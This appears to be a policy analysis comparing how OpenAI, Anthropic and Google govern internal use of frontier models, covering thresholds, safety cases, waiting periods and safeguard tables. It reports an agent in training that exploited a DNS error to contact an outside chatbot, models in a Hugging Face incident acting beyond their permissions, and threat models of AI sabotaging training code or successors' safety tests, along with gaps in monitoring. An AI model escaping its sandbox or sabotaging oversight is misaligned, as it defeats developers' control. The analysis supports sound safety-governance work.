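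OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. When the system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerted the safety, security and research teams. If the teams could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

OpenAI has since proposed going further. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, though OpenAI doubted that anyone could yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework for these practices. Google requires no safety case for further development, even at its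 highest research level.

### Anthropic's policy from 2024 to 2025

Anthropic introduced version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, and versions 2.1 and 2.2 followed in March and May 2025. Its summary of the policy, which METR quotes in its comparison of frameworks, describes capability thresholds and required safeguards. The sets of safeguards were called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that crossed a given threshold might have to meet the ASL-3 standard for security, deployment, or both.

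One threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain CBRN weapons. Such models needed ASL-3 deployment safeguards. For internal use, a lighter version of these safeguards relied on access controls and monitoring. This version was a reasonable response to misuse by people, but it offered less protection against a model that acted badly without encouragement from its user.

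Anthropic addressed that danger with a threshold for AI research. When a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to apply ASL-3 security and write an "affirmative case". In it, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would draw on evidence about the model's capabilities, its alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring.

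A model with these abilities would probably do much of its research inside Anthropic, so a convincing case would have had to address internal use. Google's safety case has a similar purpose, but Google requires it internally only for high-risk deployments. Anthropic based its requirement for an affirmative case on the model's research ability and did not distinguish high-risk internal uses from others.

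Version 2.2 also narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to protect against. Anthropic replaced this whole structure with version 3.0 in February 2026.

### The case for classifying a model once

The best argument for the extended-level design is that a model keeps its abilities wherever people use it. If it can break out of a browser's sandbox on a customer's computer, it can probably do so on the developer's network too. The developer already has to test for that ability before release and has people who decide what the results mean. By attaching internal duties to the same classification, it can protect its own systems without a second set of thresholds and tests or another committee. It also avoids having one team treat a model as dangerous while another treats it as harmless.

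Astra shows how useful this can be. OpenAI used one judgement about the model's cyber abilities to tighten weight security, restrict internal work, and strengthen release safeguards. A separate internal process might have reached the same conclusion, but OpenAI would have had to run it alongside an urgent investigation into the same abilities.

The argument assumes that a model's abilities are enough to classify its danger for every use, but access also matters, which is why there are usage thresholds. Google expects any acceleration of AI research to come more from systems of models built into workflows than from a model alone.

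The Hugging Face incident illustrates the problem. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model, about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had rated Sol High in cybersecurity. Even if the research model had the same rating, OpenAI's table required misalignment safeguards only for large-scale internal deployment, and the model was taking part in an evaluation. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs and not covered every run with tools.

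OpenAI could have closed this gap just by adding evaluations to its table, so the incident counts more heavily against OpenAI's particular rules than against extended levels in general. But even with that change, engineers could still give dangerous access to a model just below High without triggering any new safeguards.

The argument also relies on tests that developers already run, which mostly measure what a model can do. Developers also need to know how a model tends to behave when it works for hours with real tools. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring that followed whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited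 access.

This episode is somewhat reassuring because a small internal trial revealed problems before a wider launch. Google similarly plans to use both tests and information about its own research progress to decide whether a model has reached a research level. But a developer can collect this evidence only after internal use has begun, so it needs some safeguards for the trial itself, even though the results of the older tests may not require any.

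Existing approval bodies can act quickly when they have a clear finding. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI published its first warning about Astra the day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical capability.

The weakness of this arrangement is that something has to trigger a review. A planned release or a model reaching a new threshold does so, but the framework may not give anyone a reason to convene the group when a research team gives an already classified model access to the company's source code. The leaders who make the final decision also have an interest in faster research, and no customer is waiting for a public explanation of why the model is safe.

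OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. The internal stage begins when employees start using the model outside its isolated research environment. The model can then reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and the company's Slack messages. Before this stage, OpenAI now tests how well the model behaves and how easily the company can monitor it.

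## Internal use with its own threshold or its own approval step

None of the three developers has a complete separate tier for internal use, with its own trigger, safeguards and approver, though Anthropic and OpenAI have each written parts of one. Anthropic has a threshold aimed mainly at internal use, but its staff can work with a model for months before the threshold's requirements are due. OpenAI reviews a model before staff begin ordinary work with it, but the trigger is that change of stage rather than a measured capability. Anthropic has also begun a trial of a two-week delay before new models help build their successors, and others have proposed much longer delays.

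### Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI

Anthropic moved towards its present rules gradually. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic had decided that this model did not reach the research threshold that would have required an affirmative case, but it found the threshold increasingly hard to rule out and the judgement more subjective than it liked. The earlier promise meant that Anthropic would do the analysis whether or not it judged that the model had reached the threshold.

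Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February, the day staff first got access to Mythos Preview. With this version, Anthropic stopped using ASLs to set requirements for future models and began requiring regular Risk Reports. Version 3.4 lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings.

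The misalignment threshold is the usage threshold described earlier, which a system meets when its access, its abilities and people's reliance on it together make it plausible that it could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that large AI companies use extensively themselves. Such a system might manipulate how the company trains its successors, or the evidence the company uses to decide whether those successors are safe. The threshold is not limited to internal use, and Anthropic thinks it may later apply to systems in governments.

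Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that it will not carry out this kind of sabotage. While the risk is only just plausible, the argument can be simple and rest on what the model cannot do. Later, the argument would probably need several kinds of support, such as limits on the model's access, code review, monitoring of internal use, and evidence that the model does not tend to deceive people.

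These are recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet them but does not commit to doing so regardless of what other companies do. Its policy contains four kinds of statement about internal use, with different force:

| Status | What Anthropic has written |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Report on its riskier internal models, and later review its decisions to deploy them |
| Company goal | Keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff or models |
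| Recommendation to the industry | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage |
| Commitment that depends on rivals | Delay development and deployment, if necessary, until its own safety argument or safeguards are strong enough |

Anthropic publishes its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its progress toward them, but it does not treat them as hard commitments. The possible delay applies if Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model, or if all its competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic has reworded more than once in 2026. A system could therefore cross the misalignment threshold, because of its access and the company's reliance on it, without obliging Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic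 made clear in version 3.1 that it can still choose to pause.

### The internal models in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released by a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report.

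Any model that Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. Of the policy's thresholds, this one depends most purely on usage, because a model that has not become more capable can still reach it when people stop supervising its research.

Biological or chemical weapons capabilities do not require Anthropic to include an internal model in a report, although Anthropic considers them when deciding whether a newly released model needs its own analysis. Anthropic could leave out Model B, the helpful-only model in the earlier example, however extensive its knowledge of viruses, provided it added little to the risk of sabotage or runaway research. Once a report includes an internal model, Anthropic must assess that model for every danger on its list, including weapons.

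Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater misalignment or research risks than any model it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days start with that determination, not with the model's first use. If staff began using a model on 1 March and Anthropic recognised the extra risk on 1 May, the analysis would be due by 31 May, after the model had been in use for three months. For a released model, the analysis is due when Anthropic deploys it. The internal rule still matters for models Anthropic has no plans to sell, such as the one it disclosed in August 2026, because no release would prompt an analysis.

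The next Risk Report must also review decisions Anthropic made between reports to deploy in-scope models internally. It must explain how Anthropic made each decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what Anthropic has learned since. This requirement gives engineers a reason to keep good records, but the review happens too late to prevent a deployment.

Risk Reports make internal safeguards partly binding. If Anthropic describes a safeguard in a report, it must either follow that description or track and disclose any change, usually in the next report. Under this rule, a company that described monitoring all its internal agents would have to disclose it if it stopped.

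Anthropic has no separate approver for internal use. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide what it means for development and deployment. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must give their own approval only if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' systems. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an external review.

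Of the five parts of a rule, Anthropic has a separate trigger and a separate definition of the uses covered. It also has a separate requirement, but the binding part is only to analyse and disclose. Its practice has sometimes been stricter. Anthropic carried out a 24-hour alignment review before staff started using Mythos Preview, but version 3.4 does not commit it to doing the same for later models.

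### OpenAI's review between stages

OpenAI's arrangement is close to the reverse of Anthropic's, with a check before internal use but no capability or usage threshold of its own to trigger it. The three stages that OpenAI set out in November 2026 rely on different protections, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use inside isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
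| Internal deployment | Employees' ordinary work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

Classifiers here are automated systems that judge requests or actions and block dangerous ones. The table's order reflects how much OpenAI knows about a model. During research, the model has not finished its safety training, so OpenAI tries to contain it rather than rely on it to behave well. Containment is much less useful once the model is doing employees' work, because that work requires access to the company's code and messages. OpenAI calls the move to such work a major change in risk.

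Before taking this step, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays records of real Codex sessions to see how the new model tends to behave. Afterwards, OpenAI monitors everything the model does, looking particularly for attempts to send confidential data outside the company. By default, employees who use Codex must also run a tool that checks risky actions and sends them back to the user.

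OpenAI now applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons to employees as to the public. Its Preparedness Framework requires no such safeguard for internal use, even at High capability in biology, where the framework's table leaves the internal-use entry blank.

The review works only if a model stays in its stage until OpenAI moves it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a configuration error in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. If the alert counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, that was much slower than the 30 minutes OpenAI had described in August. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models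 until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

OpenAI has since set up a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This speeds up the last step, stopping the output, but someone still has to decide to give the instruction.

Internal deployment at OpenAI therefore has its own requirements, which apply before employees begin using a model for ordinary work. It has a separate approval step but mostly shares its approvers with other stages. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at any stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them all. Moving a model to a new stage triggers the review, so a model already in internal use that becomes much more capable through further training, or gets new permissions, may not face another review unless OpenAI treats it as a new model.

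OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases add a check within the research stage. OpenAI groups the guidelines under technical safeguards, operational practice and the investigation of misalignment incidents. It writes that safety documentation "should be required" before training continues, whatever the model's level, so the check would cover even a model below High. A developer following the guidelines would have to consider a run's dangers while it could still change the run. But OpenAI calls the guidelines early and expects to revise them, and its wording is weaker than a promise not to train without the documentation.

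In August, OpenAI promised to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company considered its rules outdated. Neither document is that rewrite, which does not seem to have appeared by early December. Until it appears, the three stages are a published description of OpenAI's practice, which the company could change without breaking a framework commitment.

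### Waiting periods before internal research

A developer can also delay internal use by a fixed time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this idea central to the debate in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation that included speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable systems that then do the same. Anthropic began its own trial of a shorter delay.

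Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed delaying almost all internal use. She built on a suggestion by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that companies should do AI research only with models at least nine months old. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wanted companies to release the model to the public during the delay.

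| Rule | What has to wait | Length | Start of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | Using a new frontier model to improve future ones | 14 days | After training |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same | 60 to 90 days at first | After training |
| Wang | All internal use except safety testing | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | When an auditor receives a record of the model |
| AI Futures Project | Using a model for AI research | Nine months | After training |
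| Patel | Using a model to build its successor | At least 90 days | When the public gets the model |

The 14-day delay that Anthropic is trialling is much longer than its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, but it covers a narrower set of uses, and staff could still use a new model for other work during the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Amodei presented Anthropic's actions as first steps that the company hoped to formalise, so they do not yet have the same standing as its Responsible Scaling Policy.

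Wang's version is more precise about which model the waiting period covers, since a company could otherwise test one checkpoint and then deploy a slightly different one. Under her rule, the company sends the auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. Until the wait is over, staff may use that exact checkpoint only for safety testing, though the company may keep training it.

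Suppose the wait is 10 days and a developer files checkpoints on 1, 6 and 11 June. Staff can use them from 11, 16 and 21 June. Work continues during the wait, but everyone uses a model that is at least 10 days old. Wang considered also blocking the training of the next checkpoint but decided against it, partly because that would give developers a reason to take fewer checkpoints for testing.

The rule would apply to a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum capability level would exempt harmless models. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model already causing damage. Otherwise the auditor would receive the fingerprint but could not reject the model. Wang separates the trigger, the uses covered and the start of the duty, but assigns nobody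 to decide whether the test results are good enough.

A waiting period does not by itself make tests reveal more problems. OpenAI reported in July that it found new kinds of failure in its long-running model only after some employees had started using it. Under Wang's rule, staff could not try the model on ordinary work during the wait unless the company classed the trial as safety testing. Wang expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to surface, such as those involving large groups of agents or long tasks, and so would let the period grow.

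### Lags, freezes and release first

Unlike a short testing period, a long lag sets an internal threshold that rises as a company trains better models. Let C(t) be the capability of the strongest model the company has trained by month t. Under a lag of L months, the strongest model it may use for AI research in month t has capability C(t − L).

If the company's models gain 2 points a month on some test, a nine-month lag keeps its research models 18 points behind its best one, and a 14-day wait keeps them about 1 point behind. If progress speeds up to 6 points a month, the gaps grow to 54 points and about 3 points. The restriction tightens when AI is speeding up research the most, which is what its supporters want.

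*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Eli Lifland and romeo, 2026) also describes a freeze, which bans a company from using models above a set capability level for AI research. A freeze that applies only to internal use is the simplest form of separate tier, because it bans one use above one threshold. Lifland and romeo think a cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research would be about as good as a deployment lag or slightly better, and that the two would work best together.

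In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Dewi Gould and J Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research would slow only a little because staff would keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might bring an extra year or two. These estimates count against waiting periods as a way to slow AI progress, but they do not measure the value of finding a fault before a model starts changing training code.

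Under Patel's rule, the public would get a model before the company could use it to build another, which reverses the usual order. Jacob Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, likewise wanted companies to use only released models for internal research. He calculated that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on an index of AI capability. Adam Yedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarizes Patel as reasoning that releasing a powerful model is risky but using it to build a stronger one is riskier, so a company should take the smaller risk first.

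That reasoning is sound if the same fault makes both uses dangerous, but often a fault makes only one of them dangerous. A well-behaved model could still be easy for criminals to jailbreak. A small team of vetted researchers is less likely than the public to misuse the cyber skills that kept Mythos Preview from general release. Brinton's rule would have let Anthropic use the model for research only if it also released it, which might have pushed the company towards a reckless launch.

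Patel and Brinton argue more convincingly that if a company withholds a model from the public but keeps using it for research, outsiders learn less and the risky work continues. *Beware delaying public deployment* makes the related argument that any company delaying release should also delay development and internal deployment.

### Apollo Research's mixture of the two designs

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research made their recommendations in April 2025, before any of these arrangements existed. They proposed using a framework with extended thresholds to determine how dangerous a model was, and an internal usage policy to control who could do what with it.

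A company whose shared threshold for AI research is 70 might test a model before internal deployment and find that it scores 75. The internal usage policy might then let the safety team run the model as an agent in a closed environment, let engineers ask it for suggestions, and give the sales team no access. An independent board would decide whether the company should use the model internally at all.

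The proposal's trigger belongs to the extended-level design, since the same threshold could also govern release. The other four parts are separate: the proposal distinguishes between internal uses, sets access rules for each, adds a board, and requires the decision before work starts. Such access rules also suit companies, which already have to decide which systems each employee can log in to.

A model that scores 65 shows the limit of this mixed approach. It has not crossed the shared threshold, so the test gives the company no reason to restrict access, even if a team wants the model to manage the training cluster. The board might still step in if it considered the model highly advanced, but that depends on the board's judgement or on somebody setting a lower threshold for that use.

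### Whether internal risk can come first

Most of these proposals rest on the idea that a model's danger depends on its setting. Inside an AI company, a model may have access to training systems, and staff may act on its work without checking it. It could then be dangerous at a level of ability that would pose little risk in a product, so a threshold designed for release would be reached too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) set out part of this view early on, arguing that internal use could pose unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment and that companies should manage risk throughout development instead of concentrating on release.

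There is good evidence that permissions matter. A model that can change training code itself can sabotage it if nobody notices, while one that can only suggest changes needs a person's help. But models sometimes get access that the company hasn't given them. The agent that reached an outside chatbot in September had no permission to use the internet, and neither did the models in the Hugging Face incident. Permissions are most useful for judging risk while models are too weak to get around them. After that, ability matters more. OpenAI concluded after the Hugging Face incident that developing and testing models internally becomes more dangerous as the models become more capable.

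This weakens the case for a separate tier less than it may seem, because the tier would matter mostly for moderately capable models, below the release thresholds, and a list of permissions is still a fairly good guide for those. Such a list would be a poor reason to relax the rules for a very strong model.

When staff rely on a model, they check less of its work, its mistakes spread further, and switching it off becomes more disruptive. But a threshold for reliance is harder to define, because no log shows when a company began to rely heavily on a model. A developer could use a proxy, such as the share of the model's code changes that no person reads, and set a limit of perhaps 20 per cent. Without such a figure, honest reviewers could disagree for months about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

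Reliance also tends to rise with ability, because people hand over more work to better models. If the two always rose together, a capability threshold would work almost as well as a test of reliance. But a capability threshold would miss cases where reliance rises because a company changes how it works, for instance by removing a review step to meet a deadline.

It is less clear that models have more dangerous access inside an AI company than outside it. Customers can connect a released model to a hospital's records or a bank's payment system, but they normally can't give it the chance to alter the developer's next model or that model's safety tests. Internal access is therefore unusual mainly because a model could use it to sabotage later models or speed up AI research. For weapons and cyberattacks, the number and motives of the users matter more than access, and release usually adds far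 more users than internal use does.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely inside the company but withheld it from the public. The danger from release was more pressing than the danger from internal use. A company that assumed the reverse was always true would have put its strictest controls on internal use, when release needed them more.

The Hugging Face incident, in which an unreleased model did real damage during internal work, is weak support for a lower internal threshold if that model was as skilled as GPT-5.6 Sol. It would already have been above OpenAI's High threshold, so a lower one would have changed little. The more relevant gap was that OpenAI's table had no column for evaluations.

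An extra column is enough when access changes only the safeguards a model needs at a given level. A developer needs a separate threshold when access makes a model dangerous before it reaches any level on the shared scale. The published incidents so far provide little direct evidence of this danger. The argument for a separate threshold rests mainly on the possibility that a moderately capable model could sabotage its successors if nobody was checking, and a company might not discover successful sabotage until long afterwards.

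## How each design fits tables of security and deployment safeguards

Many frameworks sort their safeguards into a security column and a deployment column. A developer that writes rules for internal use has to fit them into this scheme. Internal use and release can share a security column, with some exceptions, but not a deployment column, because they need different deployment safeguards.

### Why the deployment column splits

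Three premises lead to this conclusion:

1. The harm from stolen weights does not depend on whether the model has customers.
2. The risk of misuse by outsiders depends on who has access to the model.
3. The risk of sabotage depends on the model's permissions and on how far people rely on its work.

Earlier we wrote R(c, u) for the safeguards that a model with capabilities c needs in setting u. If the premises hold, we can divide those safeguards into a security part S and a deployment part D:

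R(c, u) = (S(c), D(c, u))

Only D depends on how people use the model.

The premise about theft holds for most models, because a thief can run stolen weights whether or not the company was selling the model. An unreleased model may be a better target, because it gives the thief abilities that nobody can buy. The main exception is a model whose developer publishes the weights, since there is nothing left to steal. Google may accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, or if similar models are already public with less protection. But a company that keeps its weights private can't relax security just because the model has no customers.

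Misuse by outsiders calls for different safeguards before and after release. If only 40 vetted employees can use a model, the company doesn't need to stop strangers from opening accounts, and an outsider would have to steal the weights or break into an employee's account. Once the model is released, the company needs identity checks, account bans and quick repairs when someone finds a jailbreak. Google also considers the size of a release, reasoning that a small private one may carry much less risk than a large public one.

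A model can commit sabotage even if nobody steals it and no customer uses it. A copy that edits training code can carry very different risks from a copy of the same model that drafts emails. Relying on a model adds to the danger because fewer people check its work.

Some deployment safeguards will always differ between internal use and release, so a developer can't avoid splitting the deployment column by applying every safeguard to every use. Refusal training would defeat the purpose of a helpful-only model, and a second reviewer for changes to training code is irrelevant to customers, who can't access that code. Other safeguards can apply to both uses. Some of OpenAI's classifiers, for example, now cover employees as well as the public.

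### Security and deployment in the published frameworks

Google comes closest to making this argument. In the footnote explaining why its research and misuse levels need different deployment safeguards, it says protecting weights against theft and unauthorised changes generally helps with both kinds of risk. The footnote compares kinds of risk rather than kinds of use, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

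Google's tables are better evidence. Each one pairs a CCL with a recommended security level and has no deployment column at all. The levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND:

| Google CCL | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| Any misuse CCL | 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's level 2 |
| Model has substantially accelerated AI progress | 3, which may add measures to stop one person from gaining access alone |
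| Model can replace any of Google's AI research teams | 4, which may add isolation of the weights and stronger data centre security |

Google bases these levels on who would benefit from a stolen model and how well society could defend itself. For example, it thinks the people a stolen model would help most with biological weapons are unlikely to be highly skilled thieves. None of its reasons depends on whether it has released the model. Google describes deployment safeguards separately, as a process of building, testing and review, because these safeguards depend more on the particular capability and need more revision.

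OpenAI makes a similar distinction within a single column of requirements. At High, its safeguards against misuse and misalignment are tied to particular kinds of deployment, but its security controls are not.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, also applied security requirements once a model existed, rather than when it was released. Anthropic could continue training a model that needed the ASL-3 security standard once it had met that standard, even if it had not yet met the deployment standard.

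The same policy shows that rules about sabotage can fit badly into a table of security and deployment safeguards. Anthropic's deployment standard covered employees as well as customers, so it was an obvious place for internal-use rules. But Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 version to withstand people trying to misuse a model, and a model could sabotage its developer without anyone misusing it. At its research threshold, Anthropic therefore required ASL-3 security and an affirmative case, but not the ASL-3 deployment standard. The affirmative case was part of neither the security standard nor the deployment standard.

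### Insiders in Anthropic's policies

Insiders are hard to place in either the security or the deployment column because they can steal a model, misuse it or alter it. Before version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

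Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who had lasting access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. ASL-3 security still had to protect against other employees, whom Anthropic called basic insider risks.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of its two thresholds. At the weapons threshold, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's refusals across the board, than through theft, and that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. At the research threshold, the danger was AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which generally did not involve theft.

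The reason about research is sound, because better protection for stored weights does little to stop a model that already has permission to work on the company's code. The reason about weapons is weaker, because one employee who posted the weights online would give many people a model without safeguards at once. Anthropic's answer depends on such a leak being very unlikely, but it gave no estimate of the likelihood.

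The exclusion also left a gap for AI agents. An agent that manages training jobs may have lasting access to the systems that process weights. A person with that access would have counted as a sophisticated insider, so ASL-3 security was not designed to stop them. Anthropic would have had to address the agent in its affirmative case instead.

In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic recommends much stronger protection against insiders once models can automate AI research. A developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. The argument has to account for the fact that internal tools have fewer restrictions than products, and that someone might modify a model without permission. The controls would probably have to apply to the chief executive and the engineers with the most access.

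The two versions conflict less than they seem to because they address models of different ability. Version 2.2 excluded these insiders for models that could replace a junior researcher, while the 2026 recommendation concerns models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. A shared security column can easily include protection that rises with ability by adding another row.

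It is harder to decide which column the new protection belongs in. Stopping a chief executive from secretly altering a model is security, but stopping them from using an unrestricted model to plan an attack is a deployment safeguard. Anthropic avoids this choice because its 2026 table has one column for its own plans and another for its industry recommendations, rather than columns for security and deployment. In the row for automated research, it sorts the recommendations by whether the harm might come from users and thieves, insiders, or the AI itself.

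That arrangement suits insiders well, but Anthropic uses it in full only for automated research. For its two weapons thresholds, it recommends arguments about people who use the developer's products or steal the weights. It does not mention employees who use internal tools, even though a helpful-only model with dangerous knowledge of biology would be such a tool.

### Whether security depends on use

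The most serious objection to a shared security column is that wide internal use makes theft more likely. More people and agents work with the model, and each may have credentials that an attacker could steal. If each account with access to the weights has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance each year of being used to steal them, the chance that the same model is stolen within a year is about 0.5 per cent with 50 accounts and about 18 per cent with 2,000.

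OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident supports the objection. By August 2026, OpenAI was applying its strictest security to work with Astra and its cyber models, and to all other cyber-related work. A less capable model could therefore need the strictest security because of its task. OpenAI also cut back accounts' permanent permissions and designed its networks so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet.

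The premise about theft can still hold, because it concerns the harm a thief could do with the weights, not the chance of a theft. A company can set one goal for a model, such as keeping the yearly chance of theft below 0.5 per cent, and take whatever measures each use requires to meet it. With 2,000 accounts, it would have to make each about 40 times safer. More realistically, it could let 1,950 people use the model through an interface that never exposes the weights and give the other 50 direct access.

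The reply works only if the security column lists goals rather than specific measures. Google uses RAND's goals and principles as its reference but does not adopt the specific measures RAND lists for each level, so two very different uses can share one of Google's security levels. A company that filled the column with specific measures, such as a fixed number of approved accounts, would soon need different entries for different uses.

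Some of the disagreement also comes from how people use the word "security". In August, OpenAI used it for measures that limit what AI systems can reach or affect. Many of these protect other systems from the model rather than protecting its weights. A sandbox that stops an agent from attacking another company's server limits harm from use, so it belongs with the deployment safeguards.

But the same sandbox might also stop the agent from copying its own weights to the internet. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists sandboxing and limited credentials among its possible safeguards against a misaligned model. Its list of security controls includes similar measures, such as isolating workloads and giving each user only the access the job requires. A company can put such a measure in both columns or choose one, but it should make sure the people responsible for each column know who maintains it.

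The reply fails for agents whose work includes changing models. Google counts preventing unauthorised modification of weights as security. Model C, the half-trained checkpoint in the earlier example, has permission to edit training code, and any edit may affect a later model's weights. If C plants a fault, it has used its authorised access for an unauthorised purpose. Locks on the stored weights would not detect this, but someone reviewing the edits might.

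S(c) is therefore best read as the minimum security for a model with capabilities c, wherever people use it. If a particular internal use needs more, the company can add the extra protection to D(c, u), alongside the monitoring and code review for that use. All uses still share the security column, but a security team also needs to check D(c, u) for additional requirements.

### Two columns with notes on scope

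The three invented models make it easier to compare layouts. The separate-tier company is harder to fit into a table because its safeguards for internal use and for release change at different scores. Its internal rules are the same as before. In this example, it also requires strong weight security from a weapons score of 60 and a research score of 70, where its release safeguards also begin. A blank cell means ordinary controls are enough.

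In a two-column table, the company has to mark each deployment safeguard as being for staff or for customers:

| Threshold | Security | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons 60 (Model B) | Strong | Staff: named users and logs. Customers: refusal training and identity checks |
| Research 40, and the model changes training code unchecked (Model C) | *Blank* | Staff: monitoring and a tested way to undo changes |
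| Research 50 (Model A) | *Blank* | Staff: monitoring and a second reviewer |
| Research 70 | Strong | Staff: *same as at 50*. Customers: monitoring for misuse |

Everything fits, with two blank cells and one repeated entry, but the company depends entirely on the notes. If someone deletes the words "staff" and "customers" to save space, the first row would require refusal training for Model B, which would contradict its purpose as the helpful-only version.

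This layout also hides gaps. The company has no rule for customers at a research score of 50, but the deployment cell contains a rule for staff, so it doesn't look empty. OpenAI uses much the same layout. In its biology row, the safeguards against misuse apply only to external deployment, and there is no blank cell to show that an internal rule is missing.

### Separate columns for internal and external use

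If the company gives internal and external use a column each, it no longer needs the notes:

| Threshold | Security | Internal use | External use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons 60 (Model B) | Strong | Named users and logs | Refusal training and identity checks |
| Research 40, and the model changes training code unchecked (Model C) | *Blank* | Monitoring and a tested way to undo changes | *Blank* |
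| Research 50 (Model A) | *Blank* | Monitoring and a second reviewer | *Blank* |
| Research 70 | Strong | *Same as at 50* | Monitoring for misuse |

The table now has four blanks instead of two, although the rules are the same. The two new blanks are gaps that the shorter table didn't show. The contradiction about Model B is gone because refusal training is clearly required for external use.

This layout suits extended levels well, since most of their rows have something to put in both columns. It is more awkward with different thresholds for internal use and release, because a threshold that applies to only one of them leaves the cell for the other blank or repeated. The company has two thresholds that apply only to internal use and one that applies only to release, so three cells in the last two columns are blank or repeated.

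The usage threshold is awkward in any table sorted by score. Suppose Model C improves from 45 to 52 and still edits training code on its own, so it now meets the conditions of two rows. The row for 50 requires a second reviewer. Once that person checks every change, C no longer edits the code unchecked and falls below the usage threshold, so the company would no longer have to keep a way to undo the changes. If the company wants both protections, it has to write both into the row for 50.

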